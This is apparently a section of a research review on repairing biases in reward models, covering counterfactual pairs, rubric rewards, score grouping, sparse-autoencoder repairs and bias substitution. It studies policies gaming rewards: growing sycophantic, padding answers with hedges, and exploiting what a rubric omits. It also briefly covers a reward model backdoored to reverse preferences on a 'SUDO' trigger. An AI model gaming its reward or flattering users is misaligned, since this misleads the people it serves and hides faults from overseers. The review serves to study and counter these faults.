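Deleting formatted responses from the training data reduced accuracy in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs instead. They found training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, then had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response and left the preferred response unchanged. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 new examples per feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

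| Feature | Change in skew | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Agreement clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The reward models had already favoured structure about as often as people did, and sycophancy less often, so reducing these preferences moved the models away from people. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Training one model against length, jargon and vagueness together lowered accuracy by about 0.9% on average.

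The combined training seems to have taught the model to choose jargon less often, but not to recognize when people like it. The jargon skew fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human 20.9%. If a model and a person chose independently at these rates, they would disagree on 34% of pairs. Actual disagreement started above 50% and fell by 15.1 points, so it was still at least that high.

The design of the new pairs may explain this. The added feature is always in the rejected response, so the pairs contain no examples where it is appropriate. GPT-4o also rewrote every rejected response, which gives the reward model another possible shortcut. That shortcut probably does not explain the improvement in the table, since GPT-4o rewrote both responses in each test pair.

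*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used similar training as a baseline for its own method. Across five reward models, the baseline raised average accuracy on the hard pairs in RM-Bench only from 52.5% to 54.5%, and it lowered accuracy for one of the five.

### Rewards with readable weights

An ordinary reward model gives one number, with no indication of what raised or lowered it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward from separate scores for named behaviours:

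reward = sum over behaviours of (weight × score for that behaviour)

The researchers started with the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a long statement of how the models should behave. An AI model turned it into a rubric of 329 items, each with a definition and a scoring scale. The experiments used 89 of them, mainly those on which the responses differed enough to be informative. Three language models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored the responses on these items and also ranked the responses by how well they followed the constitution. For each model, the researchers then found the item weights that best predicted its rankings, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to more than two responses.

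The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's rankings therefore favored sycophancy even though the constitution discourages it. In an ordinary reward model, the same preference would have been hidden among billions of parameters.

Developers can correct such a weight by hand or restrict its sign during fitting, so that good behaviours cannot have negative weights and bad ones cannot have positive weights. This restriction only removes the incentive for sycophancy. The weight on sycophancy must be negative to make a policy less sycophantic than it was at the start.

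Sycophancy is harder to score than length because praise may be deserved. The grader therefore obtained a new response to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed and checked whether the model's judgment had changed. Like the agreement penalty of Shapira and colleagues, this check depends on reliable detection. A second item covered the opposite fault, moving away from the user's view to appear independent, and the researchers penalised both.

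To test the penalty, they asked each trained policy to rate the same text twice, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings for all three models. The effect carried over from poems and mathematical solutions to arguments, which were not in the training data.

A rubric can also keep out a bias that none of its items can express. In a test with job recommendations, Gaebler and colleagues changed a growing share of the labels to favour the job that matched gender stereotypes. Policies trained with five ordinary reward models picked up the bias, which also spread to film recommendations. Policies trained with the rubric changed little, with or without sign restrictions. One rubric item measured whether a response treated men and women differently, but none recorded which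 gender benefited. The comparison was not quite equal, because the researchers fitted the rubric weights to the biased labels together with unchanged rankings from other tasks, but adapted the ordinary models using only the biased labels.

The policies learned to imitate the highest-scoring responses from a fixed set. This puts less pressure on the reward than reinforcement learning, in which a policy can discover new ways to raise its score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines that risk, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) summarises one of its cases. A judge using the rubric preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of particular content, so the policy wrote answers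 that were more complete but less concise and less accurate. Being able to read the weights would not have prevented this, because the rubric gave too little weight to concision and accuracy.

### Discarding small differences in score

Many questions have several equally good answers, but a reward model almost always gives them different scores. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a prompt asking for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner. One leading reward model scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, although both had won titles. A player who had not won scored −18.8, slightly above Farah.

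Such differences matter because many training algorithms use relative scores. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average score and usually divides by their standard deviation. Suppose four of eight equally good responses contain a list, and each list earns a bonus of 0.12. After this adjustment, the responses with lists score +1 and the others score −1, the same as they would with a bonus of 12.

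Viswanathan and colleagues remove small differences by sorting the responses into groups:

1. Score each response four times, randomly switching off 2% of the network's units each time, to estimate how uncertain its score is.
2. For every two responses, calculate the probability that their scores differ by less than a chosen limit.
3. Group responses whose scores are probably that close.
4. Replace each score with the rank of its group, such as 1, 2 or 3.

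This method sorts responses into groups, so the policy gains nothing from adding a list if the reward model's bonus for lists leaves the response in the same group. The method works on a reward model that is already trained, whereas noise-corrected losses and label smoothing change how a reward model learns. The method increased GRPO training time by 15%.

The researchers prove that suitable limits can remove every irrelevant difference without mixing good and bad responses, if the irrelevant differences are smaller than the gaps between levels of quality. A stronger bias survives, and a bias just large enough to move a response into the next group raises it by a full rank. Grouping can also hide real differences. The table shows results on questions with several right answers, where a difference below 10% of the spread in scores counts as a tie.

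| Reward model | Right answers tied with each other, and wrong with wrong: before → after | Right answer clearly above wrong: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.2% → 97.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2% → 50.4% | 98.1% → 96.0% |
| GRM | 41.4% → 78.5% | 97.0% → 82.6% |
| ArmoRM | 35.4% → 56.0% | 93.3% → 85.4% |

A further experiment planted a bias toward hedging in the preference data. In 80% of the pairs, only the preferred response followed a given instruction. In the other 20%, the responses were equally correct and the preferred one used more hedging words, such as "possibly". A policy trained on the ordinary scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it filled its answers with these words. A policy trained on the grouped scores hedged less and kept its ability to follow instructions.

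The researchers also trained policies with the four public reward models in the table, at two KL weights, and tested them on mathematics and instruction following. Grouping improved 10 of the 24 results by more than one standard deviation, and they counted none as significantly worse. One standard deviation is a lenient threshold with only three runs per setting. In one case, the average mathematics score fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because a single run failed, but that run also made the scores vary so much that the drop did not count as significant.

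### Finding unstable features inside the network

A reward model calculates its score from a hidden state in which each number mixes many features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts this hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. Each nonzero number is more likely to represent a single recognisable feature.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses this method to study preferences that reverse even though the meaning of the responses stays the same. The researchers caused these reversals mainly by having GPT-4o replace the words that most affected the score with near-synonyms, or by adding a warning to the better response and a claim of safety to the worse one. They then trained a small classifier to recognise the altered pairs and tried two repairs. Feature steering suppresses the entries that the alterations activate most.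 Learned correction adjusts each score by an amount calculated from the whole list.

The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model on only those HH-RLHF harmlessness pairs that it ranked correctly before the alteration and wrongly after it.

| Measure | Reworded responses | Added phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pairs recognised from the hidden state | 50.9% | 68.9% |
| Altered pairs recognised from the sparse list | 94.6% | 93.9% |
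| Altered pairs ranked correctly after steering | 29.5% | 25.2% |
| Altered pairs ranked correctly after learned correction | 20.5% | 81.3% |
| Unaltered pairs still correct after steering | 85.8% | 83.9% |
| Unaltered pairs still correct after learned correction | 93.8% | 96.1% |

(The first two rows give classification accuracy, for which guessing would score about 50%.)

Recognising a reversal was much easier than repairing it, especially for reworded responses, which spread the change over many features. Learned correction left accuracy on RewardBench 2 almost unchanged, while steering reduced it from 87.0% to about 81%. But steering restored 95.1% of the reversed preferences in a reward model deliberately trained to reverse them when the prompt contained "SUDO", compared with 21.3% for learned correction. The researchers left policy training to future work.

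Other researchers use related methods on ordinary biases. *SteerRM* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to formatting. Liu and colleagues train a similar encoder to recognise features such as length and confidence, then change only w, the weights in the reward model's final layer. If C is the direction in which the hidden state changes as a response gets longer, the new weights are

w′ = w − λ × [(w · C) / (C · C)] × C

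With λ = 1, moving the hidden state along C no longer changes the score. The method chooses λ separately for each feature to limit the loss of accuracy on validation pairs. Combining several edits raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 52.5% to 60.8%. The researchers also used one edited reward model for best-of-N and GRPO. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the resulting responses to be less wordy and less sycophantic, with similar overall quality.

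### When a repair creates a new bias

Correcting a bias in a reward model can go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, then made the correct answers almost three times as long. An older model favoured the long versions. Several recent ones, trained on data curated to remove a preference for length, penalised them and sometimes chose a short wrong answer instead. Removing a single direction from the hidden state reduced both faults. The method also worked for biases against expressions of uncertainty, but it did not work well for sycophancy or preferences for particular models' styles.

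Correcting one bias can also push the policy toward another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Leaving out words that express doubt makes an answer shorter, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Some of the lost accuracy may also have come directly from shorter answers leaving less room to work out a response.

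Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only accuracy and length would have thought the repair had worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias or removes something useful, even if the true reward of every test response is known. The outcome depends on the starting policy. If its short responses also tend to be overconfident, a length penalty will make overconfidence more common. With another starting policy, the same penalty may do no harm, even though the test responses and their scores are identical.

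Developers can tell these outcomes apart by comparing policies trained before and after the repair, if they measure other unwanted features as well as the true reward. The researchers reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias and found that none reported all of this evidence. The evidence for the repairs in this section also varies in what it covers.

| Repair | Must developers know the bias in advance? | Did it create a new problem? | Tested on a trained policy? |
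|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual training pairs | Yes | Possibly, by overcorrecting structure and sycophancy | No |
| Rubric with readable weights | The rubric must include the behaviour, but the weights can reveal an unexpected preference for it | Not clearly in these tests, but policies can exploit what a rubric omits | Yes, by imitating selected responses |
| Discretized scores | No | They hide some real differences in quality | Yes, with GRPO |
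| Sparse-autoencoder repairs for unstable preferences | Developers need examples of the alteration | Some correct preferences became wrong | No |
| Editing the final layer | Developers need a list of possible biases | Not in wordiness, sycophancy or judged quality | Yes, with best-of-N and GRPO |

Automated searches may reduce the need to know the bias in advance. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs, checks them with counterfactual tests, and builds training data to counter the biases it finds. It identified six biases in one reward model.

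### Checks before training on synthetic labels

1. **Count features in the labelled pairs.** For each surface feature, find the pairs in which only one response has it and see how often that response wins. This test revealed the 65.5% preference for structure in the Skywork data.
2. **Ask people about the same features.** About 100 controlled pairs per feature can identify large differences between people and a reward model. They showed that people shared the preference for structure but not the one for jargon.
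3. **Test the reward model with responses rewritten twice.** With a single rewrite, corrected typos looked like a 2-point penalty for starting with a vowel.
4. **After a repair, test every feature again.** Counterfactual training reduced disagreement with people over jargon by 17.0 points, but disagreement over structure rose by 4.7, though that rise could be due to chance.
5. **Train a policy briefly before the full run.** Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two different starting policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. Factual accuracy needs its own test, since the length penalty reduced it by 15 points without affecting multiple-choice results.
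6. **Judge the policy without the training reward or its rubric.** In the rubric case, the judge with the rubric and the judges without it reached opposite conclusions about whether training had helped.
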